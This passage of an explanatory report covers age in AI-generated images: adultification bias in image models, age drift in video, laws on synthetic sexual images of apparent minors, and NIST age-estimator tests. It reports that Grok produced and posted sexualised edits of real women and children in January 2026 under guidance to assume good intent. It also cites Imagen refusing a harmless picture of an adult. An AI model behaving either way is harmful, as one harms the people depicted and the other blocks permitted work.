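| 3 years too young | 58% | 22% |

These are illustrations, not measurements of Flux. They show that the same error figure can occur with very different shares of apparent minors. You can't tell the share from the outlier count either, because a person requested as 25 who looks 15 is only ten years off, which is too little to count as an outlier.

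The researchers could get the figure from their existing pictures. Each model drew 432 people at each requested age, and if 10% of them looked under 18, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points either way. The age estimates alone would be enough to predict how often a filter built on the same estimator would stop a request for a young adult. The researchers would need human ratings to find out how many apparent minors the filter would let through, because the estimator gets those pictures wrong.

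### Adultification in four image models

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, did use human ratings, but to test whether image models reproduce adultification. Adultification is the treatment of Black girls as older and more mature than White girls of the same age.

The researchers generated pictures of Black and White girls with requested ages of 10, 14 and 18, using Meta's public image generator, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Each model made 360 pictures, 60 for each combination of race and age, for a total of 1,440 across the four models. The prompts used the same wording for both races. The researchers chose terms for the girls' looks that would bring out the bias, so the gaps may be different with ordinary prompts.

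The researchers recruited 192 raters in the United States. A third were White, a third Black, and the rest Asian or of another race, with equal numbers of men and women. Each picture received six ratings. The raters estimated the girl's age in years and answered questions about her clothing on five-point scales. The next table gives the average estimated age of the Black girls minus that of the White girls, in years. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.

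| Requested age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

The raters also judged the Black girls' clothing more revealing in two of the models, by up to 0.27 points for Meta's and up to 0.77 for Playground's. There was no significant difference in the other two. Castleman and Korolova conclude that Meta's model and Playground show adultification bias and that Stable Diffusion and FLUX do not.

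The split is less clear on age alone. Stable Diffusion drew Black girls as younger than White girls at a requested age of 10 but as older at 18, and its gap at 18 was larger than Meta's model's. FLUX's gap of −2.7 years at 14 is one of the largest in the table but isn't statistically significant, so either its pictures varied widely or the entry contains a mistake. The evidence for a consistent age gap is strongest for Meta's model, whose gap grows steadily with the requested age.

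The gap at 14 matters most for child protection, because a girl who looks a year older is closer to passing as an adult, and a filter is more likely to miss her. This would add to any difference in how well the filter itself detects minors of different races.

The paper also prints randomly chosen examples with the raters' average age estimate for each, which allow a rough check of the generators' own errors. All eight girls with a requested age of 10 looked between 4 and 8, and all eight with a requested age of 14 looked younger than 14. Two of the eight with a requested age of 18 looked under 18. Eight pictures are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that requesting an adult age does not guarantee an adult appearance.

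FLUX's examples looked too young when the requested age was 10 or 14, and seven or eight years too old when it was 18. Exaggerating the age differences in this way would produce both the large errors and the high correlation that Novikov and colleagues found for teenagers drawn by the same model. This is only a possible explanation, because the prompts were different.

An informal check points the other way for children. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that a boy requested as 3 and a girl requested as 11 consistently looked older, with the girl appearing to be 14–16 in one picture. It attributes this to training on mostly adult faces. The check relied on a handful of pictures judged by eye, which is weaker evidence than six independent ratings per picture. Whether models tend to draw children too old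 or too young may well depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Could the raters' own bias explain the gap?

If people tend to see Black children as older, the raters may have overestimated the ages of the Black children in the images. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge this risk and point to high agreement among their raters, 0.71 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But raters who share a bias also agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't rule out bias.

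The best-known evidence for such a bias comes from *The Essence of Innocence*, by Goff, Jackson and colleagues (2014). They showed 59 students, most of them White, photographs of boys aged 10 to 17 and described each boy as a suspect in a crime. Each student judged boys of only one race. The students overestimated the ages of all groups, by the following number of years.

| Boys in the photographs | Suspected of a misdemeanour | Suspected of a felony |
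|---|---:|---:|
| Black | 2.19 | 4.53 |
| White | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| Latino | 2.58 | 2.42 |

When the story with the photograph described a felony, a serious crime, the students added about two years more to the ages of Black boys than to those of White boys. When it described a misdemeanour, there was no significant racial difference. The bias depended on the story, and the people who rated the generated girls were given no story. The study also had only about 20 students per group and no pictures of girls.

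Other studies disagree about whether the bias appears without a crime. Green, in *The Atlantic*, describes a Georgetown survey of 325 adults that found the bias for Black girls from age 5. Participants judged imagined girls, so the survey measured beliefs about maturity more than how people read faces. NC State's news release *The Older People Think a Black Child Is…* (2021) describes a study by Cooke and Halberstadt in which 152 parents guessed the ages of 40 children from photographs and did not see the Black children as older.

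Bridgewater and Yates report that their students saw Black children as younger than other children until about age 6 and as older after that. The paper's regression table seems to show the opposite trend, with a difference close to zero at age 12. Either way, these studies give no evidence that raters routinely overestimate the age of a Black teenager in an ordinary picture by two or three years.

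The differences between models are also hard to explain by rater bias alone. A fixed tendency to add years to Black girls' ages would have raised the gap in every model, but FLUX's gaps were all negative and Stable Diffusion's changed sign. If the raters added half a year throughout, correcting for it would shrink the gap for Meta's model at 18 from 2.2 to 1.7 years and move FLUX's from −0.5 to −1.0, so the two models would still differ by 2.7 years.

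This reasoning has two weak points. A different group of about 48 people rated each model's pictures, so some of the differences between models could come from the raters. The raters' bias may also depend on the picture. For instance, they might read the same dress as a sign of maturity on a Black girl but not on a White girl. The researchers could have measured the raters' bias directly, and then subtracted it, by mixing in photographs of real girls of known age.

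### Newer tests of age control

Later work has tried to give users finer control over age, and its tests share some of these problems. *AgeBooth* (2025) deals with systems that take a reference photograph and redraw the same person at a requested age. When only the prompt gave the age, the systems tended to keep too much of the photograph, so old people lacked white hair and young people looked too mature. Methods designed to edit age came closer to the requested age but often lost the person's likeness.

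*AgeBooth* reports the mean absolute error (MAE) and the average estimated age. Comparing the average with the requested age shows whether the faces tend to look too old or too young, which the MAE does not show. But the average can match the requested age even when the system is inaccurate, since a face that looks five years too young cancels out one that looks five years too old. A test needs both measures, and both depend on an age estimator.

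*Diffusion Templates* includes an add-on that takes an age as a number and uses the same design as one that adjusts a picture's brightness. In the paper's example portraits, wrinkles deepen as the number rises while the person stays recognisable. This is good evidence that higher numbers make the person look older, but it doesn't establish that a setting of 20 produces someone who looks 20. Wrinkles are also little help in telling a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

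*FairImagen* uses its three broad age groups instead of exact ages because, it argues, ages such as 35 and 38 are hard to tell apart in generated images. Broad groups make scoring more reliable, but they cannot detect the errors of two or three years that matter near 18.

### Age across the frames of a video

A person in a video should look the requested age throughout. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) distinguishes local consistency, from one moment to the next, from global consistency over the whole clip. If a woman looks 20 but briefly looks 15 as she turns her head, the video fails the local test. If her face changes slowly from 20 to 15 over a minute, each frame closely resembles the one before it, so only the global test detects the change.

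Slow changes of this kind are a known weakness of long generated videos. *EditYourself* (2026) lists lost facial detail, over-smoothed and over-saturated skin, and changes in facial hair. Viewers use most of these features to judge age. Smoother skin and a vanishing beard would tend to make a man look younger as the clip goes on, though *EditYourself* describes the changes as a loss of identity, not a change in age.

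*Vidu S2* (2026), a report by the developers of a video system, says that competing commercial products still show facial drift and changing body proportions. In its comparison with Runway's product, viewers preferred Vidu's consistency or saw no difference in 85.7% of cases. The developers were testing their own product, so the result calls for some caution, and viewers' preferences don't measure how many years a face gained or lost.

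Some tests include age but barely measure it. The checklist in *No Corners Cut* (2026) has one yes-or-no item on whether identity attributes "such as gender, apparent age and ethnicity" stay the same across four frames. A "no" doesn't show which attribute changed. Checking only four frames can also miss a short change. If a person looks under 18 in a tenth of the frames, four frames picked at random will include none of those about two times in three.

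A more precise measure would need only a small change to an existing one. *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates drift as the difference between the start and the end of a clip:

drift = | *M*(first 15% of frames) − *M*(last 15% of frames) |

*M* can be any quality score, and the researchers use sharpness and motion, among others. It could also be the average estimated age. In a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second, the start and end segments would each contain 36 frames. If the estimates averaged 21.5 at the start and 18.3 at the end, the drift would be 3.2 years.

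For child protection, the measure would need to keep the sign of the age change, because the absolute value gives the same score to a person who grows younger as to one who grows older. It would also need to include the lowest average estimated age over any short stretch of frames, because comparing only the start and end of the video misses a change in the middle.

Estimator error affects this measure too. In NIST's test video, a real man's estimated age changed while he sat nearly still. Real clips with similar movement, lighting and expressions can serve as a control. A real person does not age noticeably in ten seconds, so any drift in those clips must come from the estimator. If generated clips drift more than matched real ones, the extra drift probably comes from the generator.

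## How laws and companies treat a depicted person of uncertain age

A generated person may look 17 to one viewer and 20 to another. For realistic sexual images, European and British law depends mainly on how old the person looks. US law depends more on whether a real child was involved, and an image made without one is generally a crime only if it is obscene. Companies have to decide before the image is made, often from a prompt that gives no age.

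### United States law

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Congress's 1996 ban on sexual images that appear to be of a minor, including computer-generated ones. It also struck down a ban on material that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Earlier rulings had allowed governments to ban sexual images of children even if they weren't obscene, because making the images abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. The Court held that this reasoning doesn't extend to images made without a child. The government had argued that such images help abusers groom children, encourage abuse, sustain the market for images of real children and make cases involving real children harder to prove, but the Court found these arguments insufficient to justify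 the bans.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which changed "appears to be" to "indistinguishable from". The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said the bill was meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences. Under the definition published by GovInfo, an image qualifies if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that everyone shown was an adult, or that nobody used a real minor to make the image. The second defence is not available for altered pictures of identifiable children.

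Ordinary viewers will not all agree on whether a depicted person is a minor. If their guesses vary as much as Foitos and colleagues estimated, about 59% would think a face with an apparent age of 17 belongs to a minor, and about 83% would think so of a face with an apparent age of 14.

The PROTECT Act also created an obscenity offence, section 1466A, which covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings. The statute (*18 USC 1466A*, OpenJurist) expressly includes computer-generated images, and the minor does not have to exist. Under its main provision, prosecutors must show that the image depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

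*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026) tested this offence on generated images. Prosecutors accused a man of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a minor. They conceded that no image showed an actual child. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and on the 2002 ruling, which rejected the government's reasons for an exception. The charges for producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. Two of the three judges added that lower courts would benefit from new guidance because generated images can now be almost impossible to tell from photographs.

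The prosecution in that case described the depicted children as very young, so the appeal did not depend on a borderline judgment of apparent age. The prosecution also cited the defendant's instructions to the program. A prompt can therefore be evidence of what an image was meant to depict, even though the requested age is not the legal test.

Other courts have applied section 1466A to less realistic images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime argued that the law could not apply because the children were not real. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. The ruling doesn't directly contradict the Seventh Circuit, which considered only possession at home. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take up the case, which they said concerned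 a hand-drawn cartoon with no real or real-looking person (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

The law can also treat an image of a real adult as depicting a minor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026) describes a June 2026 trial over obscene images, made with an AI website, that depicted female celebrities as minors. The jury convicted the defendant of producing obscene images and of receiving sexual images of real children.

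### European Union and United Kingdom law

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse (2011/93/EU) covers sexual material that shows an actual child or "any person appearing to be a child". Member states may exempt material if the person shown was in fact 18 or older. This exemption suits photographs of young-looking adults, but it cannot apply to a synthetic person, who has no real age. The directive separately covers "realistic images of a child", even if nobody posed for them. States may exempt some realistic images that a person makes and keeps only for private use. The definition does not include drawings that are not realistic, although member states can ban them. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement directive that adds realistic reproductions and representations, to clarify the coverage of AI-generated material.

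In UK law, an image that looks like a photograph but is not one is called a pseudo-photograph. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the person's physical characteristics are those of an adult. This applies whatever age the prompt stated, and even if no real child was involved. For photographs of real people, the test is whether the evidence as a whole suggests that the person was under 18. In *R v Land*, the Court of Appeal held that jurors could judge a person's age from the picture without an expert's help.

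Drawings come under a narrower offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess certain pornographic images of children that are also obscene or grossly offensive. It uses the same predominant-impression test for age. A tracing of an indecent photograph falls under the stricter 1978 Act.

The next table shows how these tests apply to a realistic sexual image of a synthetic person who looks 16, although the prompt specified an age of 20, and to an unrealistic drawing of a child. In both cases, nobody used a real child's picture.

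| Law | Synthetic person who looks 16 | Unrealistic drawing of a child |
|---|---|---|
| US law on "indistinguishable" images | Fits the definition if an ordinary viewer would see an actual minor, but the defendant can prove that no real minor was used | Excluded |
| US obscenity offence | Covered if the image depicts a minor and is obscene; the Seventh Circuit protects possession at home | Same test |
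| EU directive of 2011 | Covered, with an optional exemption for some private material | Not covered, but national law may go further |
| UK law | Covered if the image is indecent and the predominant impression is of a child | Covered only by the narrower offence |

A company that offers one generator in all these places cannot rely on the age stated in the prompt and would need to judge how old the person looks in the finished picture.

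### Google's adults-only setting

Google lets developers choose whether a model can depict people of all ages, adults only or no people. According to Google Cloud, the default is all ages for Imagen 4 and two specialised models, and adults only for the rest. A developer who moved from an older model to Imagen 4 without choosing a setting could therefore have switched from adults only to all ages.

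If a developer using Google's more general interface leaves the person setting unspecified, the model determines whether to draw people, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The age of anyone it draws would then presumably depend on the model's default. Google has offered a similar setting for its video generator, Veo.

Imagen's adults-only option is supposed to produce images of adults only, but the Imagen page does not explain how the system recognises an adult or how often it makes mistakes. With this option, a request for a school class could produce a picture of adults or no picture at all.

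Google has also restricted who may generate people. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the model drew a dog walking in a park but refused to draw an adult man walking the dog. According to the error message, the setting that allowed people was available only to approved customers. Another user said that access had stopped working even though they had been approved earlier and were using the adults-only setting. These are anecdotes, but they show that clearly specifying an adult does not help when the system refuses to draw people at all.

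### What xAI told Grok to assume

Elon Musk's company xAI took a different approach to requests that leave age open. Its chatbot, Grok, can generate and edit images and is built into Musk's social network, X. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted xAI's published safety instructions for Grok. xAI banned Grok from helping with requests that clearly aimed to create or distribute CSAM, and gave this ban priority over all other instructions. It also told Grok to "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, and said that certain age-ambiguous words do not necessarily mean that a person is underage.

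This is true, since people use many such words for both teenagers and young adults, but as a safety rule it favours going ahead when age is uncertain. It also concerns only what the user meant, and an image model may draw a minor even if the user was thinking of an adult. It is unclear from the published text how much these instructions influenced the separate software that made the images, so they may not have caused the events that followed.

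### The Grok images of January 2026

X launched a feature for editing images with Grok on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Users soon asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

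X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This reduced the problem on X, but Conger and colleagues found that the restriction did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

Authorities in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable", cites the one that California's attorney general opened on 14 January. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The British government promised new laws. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation* reported plans to ban apps that create fake nude images and to make it an offence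 for technology firms to enable the creation of AI-generated CSAM.

The changes at X did not end the abuse. *An Empirical Analysis of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery on X* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. Around 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person that a user had requested. This share cannot be compared directly with the January estimates, because the study used a stricter definition and counted conversations instead of images.

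Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its investigation of X in January. On 14 October 2026 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and its handling of reports and complaints (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok and had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds for a breach, it must issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*).

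### How researchers counted apparent children

The most widely reported figure for children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) says that the group used AI-assisted classification. It also reviewed images manually. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, 12,995 sexualised images in all, of which 101 were likely to show children. The rest is simple scaling:

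101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 images

With only 101 cases, the sampling error is about 20% either way, so the 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This range assumes that the group classified every image correctly. If people reviewed only the images that software had flagged, they could remove false alarms but not find images of children that the software had missed. If the software caught 80% of these images, for example, the sample would have contained about 126 of them, and the estimate would rise to about 29,000.

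Automated counts can also be too high. In a study that did not measure age, Fontana and colleagues had a person check all 2,643 conversations that their software had flagged as sexualised. The reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them (58%), so the unchecked count would have been 73% too high. Manual review helps less with age, because reviewers disagree about whether someone looks 17 or 19.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found a lower share than CCDH's 0.5%. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. One of Google's Gemini models judged that 2% of them, or about 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger. This group includes some apparent adults, since 18-year-olds are not minors. Bouchaud examined the group by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample.

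Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of Bouchaud's period came before the surge in requests, and the studies also defined sexualised images differently. CCDH counted sexual poses and some other sexual content as well as revealing clothing. If Bouchaud's rate had applied to all 4.6 million images in CCDH's period, there would have been about 6,900 sexualised images of apparent children, less than a third of CCDH's estimate. This calculation roughly indicates how much the result depends on dates and definitions, and is not a competing estimate.

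The women in Bouchaud's sample also looked young, with a median apparent age of 22.5, and 92% looked under 30. Because so many looked only a little older than 18, a program that underestimates ages by a year or two could label many more adults as minors. Most of the pictures probably started as photographs of real people, but the researchers had no reliable way to find out their actual ages.

Neither count measures how many images were criminal. On 8 January, Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that identifies CSAM online, had found criminal images on the dark web allegedly made with Grok. The foundation called these images clearly illegal, but by then it had found no such images from Grok on X. The evidence supports an estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of sexualised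 images of apparent children on X, but not a precise number or a legal finding about each one.

### Four rules for a request that gives no age

A company can presume the person is an adult, presume the person is a minor, ask the user, or refuse. Three example prompts without an age are a request for a person walking a dog, one for the cast of a school play, and one for a sexual image of a person. The table is for a service that allows sexual images of adults. A service that bans all sexual images can refuse the last request without considering age.

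| Rule | Person walking a dog | Cast of a school play | Sexual request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume adult | Draws an adult | Draws adults, which the user probably didn't want | Goes ahead |
| Presume minor | Goes ahead with the limits for minors | Goes ahead with the limits for minors | Refuses |
| Ask | Adds a needless question | Adds a question that may improve the picture | Goes ahead only if the user gives an adult age |
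| Refuse | Blocks a harmless picture | Blocks a harmless picture | Refuses |

**Presuming an adult** fits what most users probably mean by "a person", and it lets adults request lawful material without extra steps. A company can apply this presumption to the wording of a request, as xAI's guidance did, or to the picture, as Google's setting is meant to do. Applying it only to the wording doesn't change the age the model depicts by default, so some sexual pictures could still show apparent minors, and an output filter would miss some of these. Steering the model towards people who look clearly adult would reduce the number, but it would also make pictures of school plays look odd, because the pupils would look like adults.

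**Presuming the person is a minor** has little effect on harmless requests, because a picture of a dog walker is acceptable at any age. OpenAI similarly labels borderline cases as children. The presumption burdens adults who make lawful sexual requests without stating the depicted person's age, but they would soon learn to state one. The company would then rely on the requested age, which models do not reliably follow.

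This presumption would have stopped many of the Grok edits, since X could not know the ages of the people in uploaded photographs. It would not have solved the larger problem of consent, because most of the people in those pictures appeared to be adults, and confirming that someone is an adult does not show that they consented.

**Asking** the user how old a person should be makes sense when the answer would change an ordinary picture. The cast of a school play might be six or sixteen, and the user knows which. For a sexual request, the answer leaves a record of what the user claimed to want, which could matter to an investigator. But anyone can give an acceptable age, and the model may still draw someone who looks younger. Asking is also impractical when another program sends thousands of prompts with no person there to reply.

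Refusing requests regardless of the depicted person's age avoids the risk of misjudging it. The blocked dog walker example shows that this is excessive as a general rule, but it works better for a narrow kind of content. X's restriction of 14 January, for example, covered edits that put real people in revealing clothing, regardless of their apparent age. Its weakness was that Grok's app and website lacked the same limit.

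A company can use different rules for different requests. Its generator could draw a dog walker as an adult by default, include children in a school play, and refuse a sexual request unless the user states an adult age. Even if the user does, the company would need to check the finished picture and block it if anyone in it might look like a minor. UK law treats the person shown as a child if that is the predominant impression the picture gives, whatever age the user typed.

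## What NIST's tests show about estimating age from faces

A company that wants to block pictures of apparent minors needs software that judges age, and the largest public tests of such software come from NIST. In its August 2025 results, the best program mistook about 2% of 17-year-olds for people 25 or older, and the worst mistook 52%. Most programs made this mistake more often with girls than with boys, and most often with girls born in West Africa. NIST tests only photographs of real people, so its figures apply only partly to generated images.

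### How an age estimator works

An age estimator first finds the face in the picture, crops it and usually turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features. Nobody chooses what the features stand for. Training on photographs of people of known age adjusts the network until its features predict those ages well. The features may reflect wrinkles, the proportions of the face, a hairstyle or anything else that correlates with age in the training pictures.

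The last step turns the features into an age. Some programs output a number directly. Others give each possible age a probability and then take the average. If a program gives 20% to age 16, 30% to 17, 30% to 18 and 20% to 19, its estimate is

0.2 × 16 + 0.3 × 17 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 19 = 17.5 years

The average leaves out some of what the program has calculated. A face that the program gives a 100% probability of being 20 gets an estimate of 20, and so does a face with a 50% probability of being 12 and a 50% probability of being 28, although that person may well be a child. A filter could instead add up the probabilities for all ages below 18.

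NIST also lets developers submit a separate yes-or-no function, such as an under-18 classifier, but Hanaoka and colleagues have found no evidence that it does better than comparing an estimated age with the threshold. A small difference in the rule for passing can matter more. The estimator from Unissey, a French company, outputs whole years. NIST's usual rule accepts estimates of 25 or older, while Unissey's yes-or-no function accepted only estimates above 25. The stricter rule cut the share of boys aged 14–17 who passed from 10.7% to 6.1%.

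### Why estimates drift towards common ages

Many faces could belong to people of several ages. A network that learns to keep its squared errors small will output the average age of the training people who look like the person in the picture. If the training set has far more 21-year-olds than 17-year-olds, a face that could be either is more likely to belong to a 21-year-old, and the estimate rises. In a simplified model where everything follows a bell curve,

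estimate = *w* × (age the face suggests) + (1 − *w*) × (average training age)

*w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *N*²)

Here *T* is the standard deviation of the training ages, and *N* is the standard deviation of the error in how old a face looks. If the training ages average 32, *T* is 10 years and *N* is 4 years, then *w* is about 0.86. A face that looks 17 is estimated at 19.1, and one that looks 60 at 56.1. The program is as accurate as it can be over the whole training set, but it estimates that a typical 17-year-old is an adult.

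Developers can reduce this pull by giving every age equal weight in training. NIST does not ask what is in the programs, so outsiders can't easily tell who has done this, but some results suggest that the training data had too few children. A program that the US company ROC submitted in October 2024 was wrong by 7.75 years on average for babies under one. An estimate can't be that far below a baby's age, so the program must have estimated that the babies were about eight years old on average. For the same babies, a program from Incode had an average error of 0.34 years, or about four months.

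### How NIST runs the test

Developers send NIST finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never see. The original May 2024 report by Hanaoka and colleagues covered six programs, and the August 2025 edition covers 33. Both use the same four collections, which total about 11.5 million photographs.

| Collection | Photographs | Who and how |
|---|---:|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | Visa applicants of all ages at US consular offices in Mexico |
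| Border | 2.7 million | Travellers entering the United States, photographed quickly with a webcam |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | People arrested in the United States, photographed with standard equipment |
| Application | 1.1 million | People from over 100 countries, photographed in US immigration offices with good lighting |

NIST used the same visa photographs in 2014 and in its newer tests, so the results show progress over time. The lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on these photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in the first 2024 report and 2.6 in August 2025. But no new program beat the best 2014 program on more than about two thirds of the photographs.

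### Results for teenagers

Estimators are more accurate with children than with adults, but they become less accurate as children approach 18. Regula's program, which had the lowest MAE on the visa photographs, was off by an average of 0.7 years for five-year-olds, 1.1 for ten-year-olds and 2.2 for 17-year-olds. On the immigration office portraits, its MAE for ages 14–17 was 1.5 years for boys and 2.4 for girls. The MAEs were 1.6 and 3.1 for the newest program from the British company Yoti, and 1.7 and 1.9 for the newest from the French company Idemia.

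NIST has since added a test for ages 13–16, meant for online services that admit only teenagers. ROC (2026) advertises that a program it submitted that February ranks first in this test when only each developer's latest submission is counted. *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that the same program ranked 25th on its false positive rate for ages 17–22. This rate presumably counts people in that age group whom the program places between 13 and 16. In a filter for generated images, most of those mistakes would be false alarms about young adults, so a program that ranks first on MAE for teenagers can still be an inconvenient choice.

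### What an age buffer does

A program's MAE can be used to estimate roughly how many minors it mistakes for adults, assuming its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. The standard deviation of the errors is then the MAE times √(π/2), so an MAE of 3 years means a standard deviation of about 3.76 years.

With a threshold of 18, a 17-year-old passes as an adult if the estimate is at least one year too high, which happens about 40% of the time. With a threshold of 25, the estimate must be at least eight years too high, which happens about 1.7% of the time. But the higher threshold also means the program wrongly flags a 22-year-old about 79% of the time. The next table adds a group whose ages the program overestimates by 2 years on average and one whose ages it underestimates by 2 years.

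| | No shift | 2 years too old | 2 years too young |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17-year-old passes a threshold of 18 | 40% | 60% | 21% |
| 17-year-old passes a threshold of 25 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 22-year-old flagged at 25 | 79% | 60% | 91% |
| 30-year-old flagged at 25 | 9% | 3% | 21% |

Overestimating a group's age leaves its children less protected, and underestimating it blocks more of its adults. In this example, 17-year-olds in the overestimated group pass the threshold of 25 about 14 times as often as those in the underestimated group. A table of MAEs would not show this difference, because the MAE is 3.4 years for both groups.

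Real programs do worse than the bell curve predicts. Yoti's newest program had an MAE of 3.1 years for girls aged 14–17 in the office portraits. If its errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, 2.7% of these girls would pass a threshold of 25 even if they were all seventeen and a half. The measured share was 5.6%, although the group included girls as young as 14. Either the program tends to guess too high for these girls, or it makes very large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, or both.

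NIST's main figure for this test is the miss rate for 17-year-olds in the office portraits, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The rate was 2.4% for Idemia's August 2024 program and 1.9% for its June 2025 program. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest rate on 15 May 2026 was 1.7%, from the German company Dermalog. That figure is uncertain by 1 percentage point either way, so the lead over Idemia may be chance. Dermalog's previous program missed 15.2%. If that is the same measure, the improvement is too large to be chance.

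The right threshold depends on the program. To keep the miss rate for 17-year-olds at 1%, the best programs of August 2025 needed a threshold of 26, Yoti's newest needed 30, and Dermalog's needed 32. A company that uses 25 because it is customary may get much less protection than it expects.

Better software would do little to reduce false alarms at a fixed threshold, but it would allow a lower threshold. In NIST's calculation for adults aged 18 to 71, which weighted every age equally, Regula's program flagged 12.6% at a threshold of 25. A perfect estimator would flag 13%, because seven of those 54 ages are below 25. The false alarm rate would be higher for a generator that mostly draws young adults. If their ages were spread evenly from 20 to 39, even a perfect estimator would flag a quarter of them at that threshold.

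Misses also depend on which minors appear. For Regula's program, the miss rate at a threshold of 25 rises from 0.1% at age 14 to 2.4% at age 17. NIST's report combines such rates into a single figure:

weighted miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ *m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

For each age *i* below 18, *w*ᵢ is that age's share of the population, *p*ᵢ is the likelihood that someone of that age tries to pass, and *m*ᵢ is the miss rate. NIST assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and calls this assumption ad hoc. A company with a generator could replace *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ with the share of its pictures that show a person of each apparent age. Regula's rates would give an average miss rate of 1.0% if the depicted minors were spread evenly over ages 14 to 17, and 2.4% if they all looked 17.

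### Differences by sex and region of birth

With 30 of the 33 programs, girls aged 14–17 passed a threshold of 25 more often than boys did. Among 17-year-olds, girls born in West Africa had the highest miss rate in 25 programs, and boys born in Eastern Europe usually had the lowest. The next table gives miss rates for 17-year-olds in the office portraits at a threshold of 25. Each program listed is its developer's latest as of August 2025, except Neurotechnology's.

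| Developer | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idemia | 7% | 1.3% | 3% | 3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Regula | 9% | 1.3% | 2% | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics | 22% | 1.4% | 2% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti | 14% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog | 14% | 29% | 31% | 5% | 5.4% | 6% |
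| Neurotechnology, 2023 | 64% | 24% | 12% | 84% | 36% | 6% |

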